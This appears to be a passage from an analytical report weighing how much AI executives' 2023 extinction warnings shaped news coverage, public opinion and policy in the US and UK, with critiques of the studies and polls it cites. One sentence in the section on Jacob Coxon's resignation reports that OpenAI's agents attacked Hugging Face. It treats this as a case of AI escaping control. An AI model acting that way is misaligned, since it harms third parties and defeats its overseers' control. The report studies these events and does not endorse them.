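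None of these studies counted how often journalists quoted companies about catastrophe. People in the industry mostly talk to reporters about what their products can do. Nielsen cites a review of 30 studies, most of them from before ChatGPT, which found that coverage of AI was largely positive and treated it as an economic story. An industry that dominates the news does not necessarily make coverage more fearful, and for years AI companies encouraged optimistic coverage instead.

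Companies can also benefit from coverage they did not inspire. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. All three often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. The researchers rejected the common complaint that journalists had simply hyped AI, but one of them, João Magalhães, said journalists had ended up serving the big technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable.

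### The surge that followed ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) provides the best measurements of the increase in coverage. It covers 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published on 18 of the most visited English-language news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The average rose from 132 articles a month before the release to 842 after it. At most of the sites, between half and three-quarters of the later articles mentioned ChatGPT.

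The researchers also used software to identify words associated with danger, such as "risk", "harm" and "warn". The share of articles with at least one such word in a sentence about AI rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Words for warning became three times as common relative to all other words.

About 50 articles about AI a month mentioned danger before ChatGPT's release (37.7 percent of 132), and about 377 did afterwards (44.8 percent of 842). If the share had stayed at 37.7 percent, the number would still have risen to about 317. Roughly four-fifths of the increase therefore came from the growth in articles about AI, and the other fifth came from a larger share of them mentioning danger.

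The surge in media attention began at the end of November 2022, before any of the executives' 2023 warnings, so ChatGPT must have started it. The warnings could still have kept it going in the spring. Ryazanov and colleagues did not try to establish causes or break the warnings down by speaker. The articles they studied also end on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement.

Much of the danger described in the coverage had nothing to do with extinction. In a sample of sentences read by hand, the share presenting AI as a source of danger roughly doubled, partly because of worries about fraud, abuse and cheating in exams. Vague references to the dangers of AI also doubled, to between 28 and 31 percent of the sample. Talk of extinction may account for some of these, but a sentence that only mentions "AI risks" doesn't show which risks the writer had in mind.

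References to leaders also became more common, but the researchers counted politicians as well as company heads. Their example is a sentence calling Altman "the tech titan of the AI age" because of ChatGPT, and he would have been famous in 2023 even without his warnings.

### Four events in the spring of 2023

Four events in particular brought talk of catastrophe into the news that spring, and the three chief executives took part in only two of them.

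| Event in 2023 | Who led it | Part played by the three chief executives |
|---|---|---|
| Letter calling for a pause, March | Future of Life Institute, with academics and some business leaders | None signed |
| Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, 1 May | Hinton | None |
| Senate hearing, 16 May | A Senate subcommittee | Altman was the best-known witness |
| Extinction statement, 30 May | Center for AI Safety, with scientists and executives | All three signed |

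No one seems to have published a count of the articles or internet searches that each event produced. The nearest figure is from a University of Nottingham blog post, which reports that a news database search on 8 June 2023 found more than 2,000 articles containing both "existential risk" and AI. This total combines coverage of the four events with earlier coverage and with a story from that week in which an adviser to the British prime minister said AI might be able to kill many people within two years.

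Daily counts would help but would be hard to interpret, because GPT-4 came out about a week before the March letter and the other three events all happened in May. Coverage of each event also brought up the earlier ones. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called the extinction statement "yet another warning" and then immediately described the March letter.

The headlines about the extinction statement are better evidence of the executives' influence. The Center for AI Safety titled its press release "Top AI Scientists Warn" and named Hinton and Yoshua Bengio before Altman and Hassabis. But the headline on Roose's New York Times article credited the warning to "Industry Leaders", and Roose noted in his first sentence that they were building the technology themselves. DW's headline mentioned "top AI executives", and Goudarzi listed Altman and Hassabis before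 Hinton.

The Center had offered journalists a story about scientists, but several wrote about the executives instead. This was presumably because Hinton had given his warning four weeks earlier, while a group of company heads warning about their own work was new and rather strange. The statement would very likely have received less coverage without the executives.

It is unclear how much less media attention the warnings would have received without the executives, because scientists could make headlines on their own. The Columbia Journalism Review, a magazine about the press, collected breathless headlines about AI. One, from a story that involved no chief executive, reported that the "Godfather of AI", Hinton's nickname, thought AI could kill humans and that there might be no way to stop it.

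Reporters also wrote about why the executives had signed. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), published a week after the statement, reported the accusations of hype and distraction, including Emily Bender's complaint about "AI bros". Some of the extra attention the executives attracted was therefore hostile to them.

The subject was already well established in the news when Altman spoke to the Senate. In April the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns for public awareness of existential risks, picked seven recent news items for a survey. They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell on CNN, the psychologist Gary Marcus on CNBC, and Eliezer Yudkowsky in Time calling for a shutdown of AI development. None of the seven titles named the head of an AI company. A campaign group's selection isn't a fair sample of the news, but it shows that large outlets were reporting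 the danger without the executives' help. The story was already running in March, and the executives most likely made it considerably bigger in May.

### The share of coverage about extinction

Even at its peak, coverage of extinction was a small part of the news about AI. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They found that 16,312 of the articles mentioned harms or risks, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to assign each of these to one or more categories.

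| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, the existential category contains about 1,180 articles, less than 3 percent of all the articles about AI that the researchers collected. The category's share of articles about harm varied a little between regions. It was 9.0 percent in Europe and 6.7 percent in North America, where most of the companies are. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones.

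These figures are approximate. When the researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with their own on 1,060 examples, about 15 percent were plainly wrong, and others were debatable. Paywalls and dead links also kept them from reading almost three-quarters of the articles they found. The results also depend on the choice of categories. Environmental risk came last here, but *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a six-country study by the same team, grouped it with socioeconomic risk, and the combined category was among the most common.

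An average over nearly three years also hides any peak in the spring of 2023, and a front-page article counts the same as one that hardly anybody read. Still, the share is too low for warnings of extinction to have generated most of the news about AI, or even most of the bad news. Bruinsma and colleagues found that from 2022 opinion writers in Sweden put more emphasis on concrete, short-term risks, despite the talk of extinction.

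The executives may have inspired much of the coverage in the small existential category. Allaham and colleagues did not record who gave the warnings, so their data cannot confirm this.

### How to measure the executives' effect

No published study seems to have isolated the executives' effect on media coverage. In October 2024, Fabrizio Gilardi, Anita Gohdes and three other researchers called for independent research into what drives popular stories about AI, according to the Hertie School in Berlin, where Gohdes works.

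A researcher could start with daily counts of articles that mention both AI and extinction, and compare them with articles about AI that don't mention extinction. Suppose that before a warning the daily figures are 40 and 400, and that afterwards they are 160 and 600. Other coverage of AI has grown by half, so one would have expected articles about extinction to grow from 40 to 60 without the warning. The warning therefore added about 100 articles a day. If a similar warning from scientists alone added 70, the executives' participation was worth about 30. (These numbers are invented.)

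Similar warnings are hard to find, because no two have the same wording, timing and list of signatories, and there were only a few in 2023. A researcher would need dozens, preferably including some that came out on the same day as an earthquake or an election. If the executives' warnings matter, coverage of extinction should grow less after the ones that other news crowded out.

An experiment would be more convincing. The next time a group publishes a joint warning, it could randomly split the newspapers on its list into two halves and send each an accurate press release, one beginning with the executives and the other with the scientists. The difference in how many newspapers ran the story would show how much the executives' names influence editors, though it would not settle what happened in 2023.

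### What the public came to believe

News about extinction seems to change people's minds, at least for a few minutes. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory recruited 350 Americans online, divided them into seven groups of 50, and had each group read or watch one of seven news items. Before and after doing so, participants named three things that might cause human extinction within a century, estimated the chance that AI would cause it, and rated their concern about that from 0 to 10.

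| News item | Participants more aware of AI as a cause of extinction | Rise in average estimate | Rise in average concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on AI "going rogue" | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| Time, Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Time, Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | not given | about 4 points | 1.3 |
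| Fox News article, Geoffrey Hinton | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |
| Fox News video, White House response | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |

The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets are more persuasive, because over 80 percent of participants expressed some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time, compared with fewer than 60 percent on average for Fox News. But with only 50 people in a group, a result of 48 percent could easily be off by 14 points in either direction, so the first four rows are indistinguishable, and even the gap between them and Fox News could be due to chance.

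The Observatory also describes no control group. People who answer the same questions before and after reading an article about AI can guess what the researchers hope to find. Nobody checked whether the effect lasted a week. None of the items featured an AI executive, so the survey cannot show whether Altman would have been more or less persuasive than Russell.

The answers people gave before they saw anything are its most useful result for judging the executives. In a first survey in December 2022, 6.9 percent named AI as a possible cause of extinction, and by April 2023, 12.3 percent did. Public awareness was therefore growing before Hinton left Google, Altman testified to the Senate and the extinction statement came out. The Existential Risk Observatory thought coverage of ChatGPT might explain the growth, and at least 80 percent of participants in each April group had heard of the chatbot.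 The March letter may have contributed too.

After the extinction statement, pollsters began asking people whether they agreed with it. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compare three groups who saw the same 22 words:

- In July 2023, 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed, in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute.
- In 2024, about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed.
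- In March 2026, 93 percent of 89 people at a public talk at Harvard agreed before it began, and 96 percent afterwards.

The polls can't show that the statement persuaded anyone, because nobody had asked the question before it appeared. Agreeing is also easy, since people don't have to choose between AI and other priorities, and some will agree with almost any sensible-sounding sentence a pollster reads to them. The undergraduates answered a year after the voters and agreed much less, probably more because they were Harvard students than because public opinion had changed.

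The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, its co-author and the president of Yudkowsky's institute, gave the talk and then helped write the study. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity, and none lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised it and 2 lowered it. Evidently, a campaigner can easily persuade newcomers in a sympathetic audience without an executive present.

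### Whether the speaker matters

An executive might be more persuasive than most people because he knows the technology and appears to be speaking against his own interest, or less persuasive if listeners suspect he is selling something.

To test how much the speaker matters, researchers could show everyone the same warning and vary only the name on it, but no one seems to have published such an experiment. The closest is in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), where AI experts were randomly assigned a passage by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. The passages also differed in argument and style, so a difference in the experts' reactions could come from the text as easily as from the person. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments varied the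 subject of the headlines, not the speaker.

A proper test would be cheap but would need more people than the Observatory had. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines moved opinion by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If individual answers typically differ from the average by about one point, a researcher would need roughly 250 people per version to detect that difference reliably. Swapping Altman's name for Hinton's would probably have a smaller effect than adding the warning did, and detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. One version should carry no name, so that the researcher could tell whether Hinton's name had strengthened the warning's effect or Altman's had weakened it.

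### Jacob Coxon's resignation

By September 2026 an employee could attract enormous attention by accusing the executives. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, although he was better known and made much the same complaint. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", got about 1 million views in the first two days.

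Views are a poor measure of belief, because one person can see a post many times, and many people who saw Coxon's must have scrolled past it or laughed at it. But his post got sixteen times as many views as Leike's, a difference too large to explain by who the speakers were, especially as Coxon was less prominent.

Lichtenberg thinks the audience had changed. Opposition to data centres had become a national cause in the spring of 2026, and by September 64 percent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not good. People who were already angry at AI companies over their electricity bills were ready to hear worse about them. This is plausible, but there were other differences. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, so the idea of AI escaping control no longer sounded like science fiction. Evan Hubinger and two other Anthropic researchers also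 publicly backed Coxon within days.

Luck may have played a part. Lichtenberg describes what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it to others. An early repost by the right account can start a cascade. Cascades can spread true warnings as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence about whether he was right.

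Coxon did not run a company, and the executives had good reason to wish he had kept quiet. Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace a few days later, so in this case an employee may have influenced an executive's public message. But Coxon was repeating a claim that his former bosses had been making for years. A reader in 2026 who saw an Anthropic researcher warn of extinction could easily learn that Anthropic's chief executive had signed a statement about it in 2023, which must have made the warning harder to dismiss.

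## How much policy attention the executives drove

Governments paid far more attention to AI in 2023 than before, and the three executives met many of the politicians involved. Official records and guest lists make these meetings easier to trace than a news story's effect on its readers. But politicians often ask to see a company head because they are already interested in the subject, so a meeting could be either a result or a cause of their attention.

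### Altman's meetings in Washington

In January 2023 Altman spoke at an off-the-record breakfast for members of Congress, organised by the Aspen Institute, a think tank. He answered questions and previewed GPT-4, which OpenAI released two months later. By early June he had discussed AI with at least 100 members, nearly a fifth of Congress, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023).

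Altman spent much of his time there showing people the product. On the evening before his Senate testimony in May, he had dinner at the Capitol with about 60 members of the House. He answered questions for two and a half hours and had ChatGPT write a bill naming a post office after one of the hosts, Representative Ted Lieu. When the two men met in March, Altman had warned that AI might devastate the labour market. With Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, he talked about regulation and China. The New York Times account of these private conversations does not mention extinction, though it relied on what lawmakers chose to repeat.

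Lieu was worried about AI before he met Altman. In January he had introduced a resolution written by ChatGPT and published an article about how much AI frightened him. Altman may have clarified Lieu's views or given him new ideas, but he did not create Lieu's interest in AI.

OpenAI had tried similar lobbying in 2021, when it sent its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to show lawmakers DALL-E, a system that makes images from written descriptions. No comparable rush of dinners and hearings followed. By 2023 lawmakers and their staff could use ChatGPT themselves, which is probably the main reason so many of them wanted to meet OpenAI's chief executive.

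### The Senate's welcome

Senators treated Altman unusually well on 16 May. *How the CEO behind ChatGPT won over Congress* (Fung, 2023) describes Senator Cory Booker repeatedly calling him "Sam" while using the other witnesses' surnames. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, called him "so refreshing" afterwards. The technology executives Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sundar Pichai had testified in earlier years only after threats of subpoenas and public embarrassment.

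Fung attributes the warmth partly to timing, since OpenAI had not yet had a public disaster, and partly to Altman's request for regulation. Many senators also regretted that Congress had shielded online platforms from liability in the 1990s. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said he did not want to repeat that mistake. Altman told the senators that OpenAI, unlike a social media company, did not design its systems to maximise the time people spent on them.

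Some people were less impressed. The linguist Emily Bender complained that the head of a company facing regulation had been able to put on "a magic show" for the regulators the night before. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican at the hearing, said it was too early to be very complimentary about OpenAI.

Altman probably influenced what Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed. He recommended licences in May, and they put forward a licensing plan in September. But by then their subcommittee had also heard from Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, so the plan cannot be credited to Altman alone. Blumenthal was also interested in AI before Altman testified. He opened the May hearing with a recording of a clone of his voice reading a statement that ChatGPT had written.

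*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The paper counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but elsewhere gives the number of witnesses as 21. It identifies three beliefs that senators shared with industry: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies should build it in line with American values. Senators sometimes repeated the industry's hopes without its qualifications. Altman said OpenAI's tools might one day help cure cancer but could not do so yet. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

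If Leach is right, the industry's main effect on these senators was to make them hopeful about AI and doubtful that anyone could slow it down, which is very different from persuading them that it might kill everyone. But even if senators and executives shared these beliefs, that doesn't show who persuaded whom. One of the paper's examples of the belief that AI is inevitable is an Nvidia executive's remark, at the third hearing, that the AI genie was already out of the bottle. Booker had used the same metaphor at the first hearing.

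### The White House meeting and the July commitments

On 4 May, twelve days before the Senate hearing, Vice President Kamala Harris and other senior officials met Altman, Amodei, Pichai and Satya Nadella, but not Hassabis. The officials had invited the executives and told them in the invitation that President Biden believed companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them, according to The Sociable's *Tech CEOs called to White House to discuss AI risks* (2023).

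The White House (2023) wrote that officials had called the meeting to share their own concerns, including safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values. Its official account does not mention extinction. AP's *Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about AI risks* (2023) reported that Biden dropped in and told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger".

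The administration had been working on AI before any of the executives' warnings that year. It published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles about discrimination, privacy and similar problems, in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The four executives contributed mainly by attending the May meeting, which made it more newsworthy and gave officials someone to press for promises. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told The New York Times that his company and OpenAI had coordinated their messages before the meeting.

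In July Harris also met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders. The White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023) records that she rejected the idea of having to choose between innovation and protecting the public. These groups worried mostly about harms AI was already causing, which were closer to the administration's own concerns than extinction was.

On 21 July seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test their models before release, with outside help, for dangers such as biological weapons and hacking. They also promised to protect their models from theft, to develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and to study bias and privacy.

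The companies had considerable influence over these promises because the White House could not force them to agree to anything. One of the dangers they agreed to test for was a model's ability to copy itself, as Altman had recommended in May. Outside researchers had already tested GPT-4 for this ability before its release, in the exercise that produced the CAPTCHA story, so the idea did not originate with him.

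The voluntary commitments did not make Schumer less eager to pass a law, at least in public, though such promises can have that effect on officials. After meeting technology executives in September, he mentioned the commitments but said the government still needed rules for "rogue companies", according to Akin Gump's *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum*.

### From the London meeting to the summit

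British officials had mentioned extreme risks from AI before they met the three executives. The government's National AI Strategy of September 2021 promised to take the long-term risk of badly aligned AGI seriously. The subject was still marginal in March 2023. A white paper on regulation that month mentioned existential risk only in passing and proposed a "pro-innovation" approach, with no new regulator and no immediate legislation.

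On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in London. They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Sunak was thus willing to mention existential threats in a public document six days before the extinction statement appeared. Because the government published the document as a joint statement with the companies, it does not establish who raised the subject.

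Two weeks later, on 7 June, Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety that autumn. The announcement described the previous week's extinction statement as a warning from dozens of experts.

The executives probably made more difference in Britain than in Washington. The heads of all three companies met the prime minister together, and the government adopted their language almost immediately, then organised an international meeting on the kind of danger they had described. The executives could also offer the government access to the most powerful models for testing, which scientists could not.

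But Sunak had his own reasons. He wanted Britain to lead the international discussion, and in the joint statement he presented AI safety as work that the G7 group of rich democracies had already begun. He also wanted investment. Two days after the London meeting, he thanked Pichai for Google's role in British technology and talked to him about growth, according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023). The government had announced its £100 million AI taskforce in April, before the London meeting. The extinction statement might have been enough to prompt a summit even if Sunak had never met the three men.

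### Guests at the AI Insight Forums

In June Schumer promised a series of private meetings where senators could learn about AI. He listed "guarding against doomsday scenarios" among the topics, along with jobs, copyright, privacy and national security. The nine meetings, called AI Insight Forums, ran from 13 September to 6 December and had 165 guests, according to *2023’s most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023).

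Altman, Zuckerberg, Pichai and Elon Musk attended the first Senate AI Insight Forum, which became a symbol of industry influence. More than 65 senators came, but the organisers did not let them ask questions. Union and civil society leaders also attended, so Lazzaro is wrong to write that only powerful technology executives were invited. The guest lists in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) allow a rough comparison between the first forum and later ones.

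| Forums | Guests | Guests from industry |
|---|---|---|
| First | 22 | about 13 (60%) |
| Second to sixth | 86 | about 31 (36%) |
| First six together | 108 | 44 (41%) |

"Industry" is also a broad category that includes a payments company, a job-search site and the owner of several dating apps. Only 4 of the 143 guests listed for the last eight forums worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The three companies were prominent on the day when most senators and reporters were watching, but nearly absent from the more detailed discussions later.

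The eighth forum was on doomsday scenarios. Schumer began by giving each of the 17 guests thirty seconds to estimate the probabilities that AGI would end in disaster and that it would go well. Malo Bourgon, the head of Yudkowsky's research institute, told Miller he was encouraged to hear senators discuss the subject. Only two senators besides the four hosts attended any part of the forum.

OpenAI and Anthropic each sent a senior employee, who sat with Bengio, Russell, Andrew Ng and a partner at Marc Andreessen's investment firm. Russell said afterwards that several guests had put the risk at zero, and that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. He did not name them, and he was not a neutral observer. If his account is right, most of the industry guests told senators that day that there was no risk.

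The final forum, held the same day, was about national security. In opening remarks of about 450 words, Schumer mentioned China, its government or its investors eight times. Several technology companies used the session to ask for more government spending on AI.

### Scientists, fellows and officials' own experience

Bengio and Russell had some of the same opportunities as the executives. They testified beside Amodei in July and attended the forum on doomsday scenarios. Max Tegmark, whose institute organised the letter calling for a pause, attended the second forum. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google made the news on 1 May, three days before the White House meeting. That was almost certainly too late to have prompted the meeting, but everyone in the room had probably heard his warning.

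Scientists had more success getting senators to consider the danger than getting them to accept a pause. Bengio and Russell had both signed the pause letter. At their hearing, Blumenthal said that some experts wanted a pause but that he did not think it would happen, because companies were in a gold rush. The executives had never asked for a pause, and the senators ended up much closer to their position on this question.

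Some congressional staff also had ties to people who worried about AI. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Schumer's three co-hosts each had one of these fellows, and so did Blumenthal, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for such staff. Lazzaro (2023) summarises Politico's report in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*.

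Critics told Politico that the fellows belonged to a network that was pushing Washington toward long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict companies now. The fellows could have had a lot of influence, since they were in the office every day and a busy senator may rely on the one person there who understands AI. However, the summary includes no example of a bill or hearing that a fellow changed. Senators who accept an AI fellow are also likely to be interested in AI already.

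It is also debatable whether these fellows count as rivals to the executives. Open Philanthropy had given money to OpenAI and had personal ties to Anthropic's founders. But it had funded work on AI's dangers since well before ChatGPT, and a fellow who believed in those dangers might want stricter rules than the companies did.

Officials' own experience of AI is easy to overlook because it leaves few records. A White House official said in May 2023 that Biden had tried ChatGPT. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, later said that the president had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is an AI. Biden didn't see the film because of lobbying, but it may have influenced him as much as some of his meetings did.

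### What interviews and news reports can show

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 paper by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, tried to study the industry's influence more systematically. It used 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts to examine how companies might achieve regulatory capture.

Experts named agenda-setting as an important form of influence in 15 of the interviews and advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13. They mentioned status in seven. One expert said elected officials want to be close to "the cool tech CEO", which fits how the Senate received Altman.

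These experts' examples of agenda-setting included claims that regulation would help China win an AI race or hold back innovation. They mostly did not mean talk of extinction. Most feared that this influence would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. One thought that Anthropic's scaling policy and the White House commitments "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

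Interviews are useful for this subject because a lot of lobbying happens in private, but they are a poor way to measure its effects. The interviewer showed the experts a list of possible mechanisms before asking which mattered most, so some may have named one they would not have thought of themselves. The experts included only one current and one former congressional staffer, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The 15 experts' view that agenda-setting is important is evidence of informed opinion, but it does not show that any official changed his or her mind.

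*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) used news reports instead. The researchers listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 articles about four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 examples. The most common kinds were arguments against regulation, such as the claim that it stifles innovation, and attempts to evade or reinterpret existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright.

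This is further evidence that companies usually argue against regulation by calling it a burden and seldom need to frighten anyone. But the count depends on what journalists found newsworthy, so it may miss a quiet meeting that changes a law and include several reports of a loud complaint that changes nothing. Birhane and colleagues also selected the articles around events where governments were discussing AI rules, so we can't infer from 249 examples in 100 articles how common capture is elsewhere.

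To find out what a meeting with Altman achieved, a researcher would need to know what each member of Congress would have done without it. Suppose that 30 of the 100 members he met went on to sponsor an AI bill, compared with 44 of the other 435. That is 30 percent against 10 percent, which looks like a large effect. But suppose 20 of those 30 sponsors had already been working on AI when they met him, as Lieu had, and none of the other 435 members had. Among the 80 members who were new to the subject, only 10 sponsored a bill, or 12.5 percent, and most of the effect has disappeared. (These numbers are invented.)

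Changes to a document are better evidence of influence. With OpenAI's 2022 paper for EU officials, readers can compare what the company asked for with the next draft of the law. No one has published a similar record for the American meetings of 2023.

### What became binding

Attention did not reliably lead to legislation. Schumer said in November 2023 that legislation was months away. A few weeks later, Axios' *AI Insight Forums in review* (2023) concluded that Congress's plans were hardly clearer than six months earlier. In May 2024, Schumer and his co-hosts published a roadmap that called for spending $32 billion a year on AI research and left most regulatory questions to Senate committees.

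| Idea under discussion in 2023 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Federal licences for the most capable models | Congress did not enact them |
| Safety tests before release | Companies promised them in July 2023. In October Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their results to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| An international agency with inspectors | Countries at the British summit signed a declaration, and several set up institutes to test models, but no such agency exists |
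| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | The EU AI Act has imposed them since August 2025, with extra duties for the most powerful models |
| Published safety plans | California and New York have passed laws requiring them from the largest developers |

The executives had the most success with voluntary or temporary measures. They asked for an international body and compulsory tests, but got a summit and, for the most part, promises of testing. They had less to do with the rules that lasted. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and OpenAI lobbied to soften it. One European expert told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to raise the computing threshold for the strictest category to cover fewer models.

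Congress passed a law in 2025 against publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The law deals with a harm that was already happening, and it had nothing to do with the executives' warnings of catastrophe.

Still, the commitments that executives made to the White House in 2023 were useful to some legislators. Scott Wiener could point to them when OpenAI opposed his California bill in 2024. The executives may have agreed to them partly to avoid regulation, but this made it harder to argue that a law requiring the same things was unreasonable.
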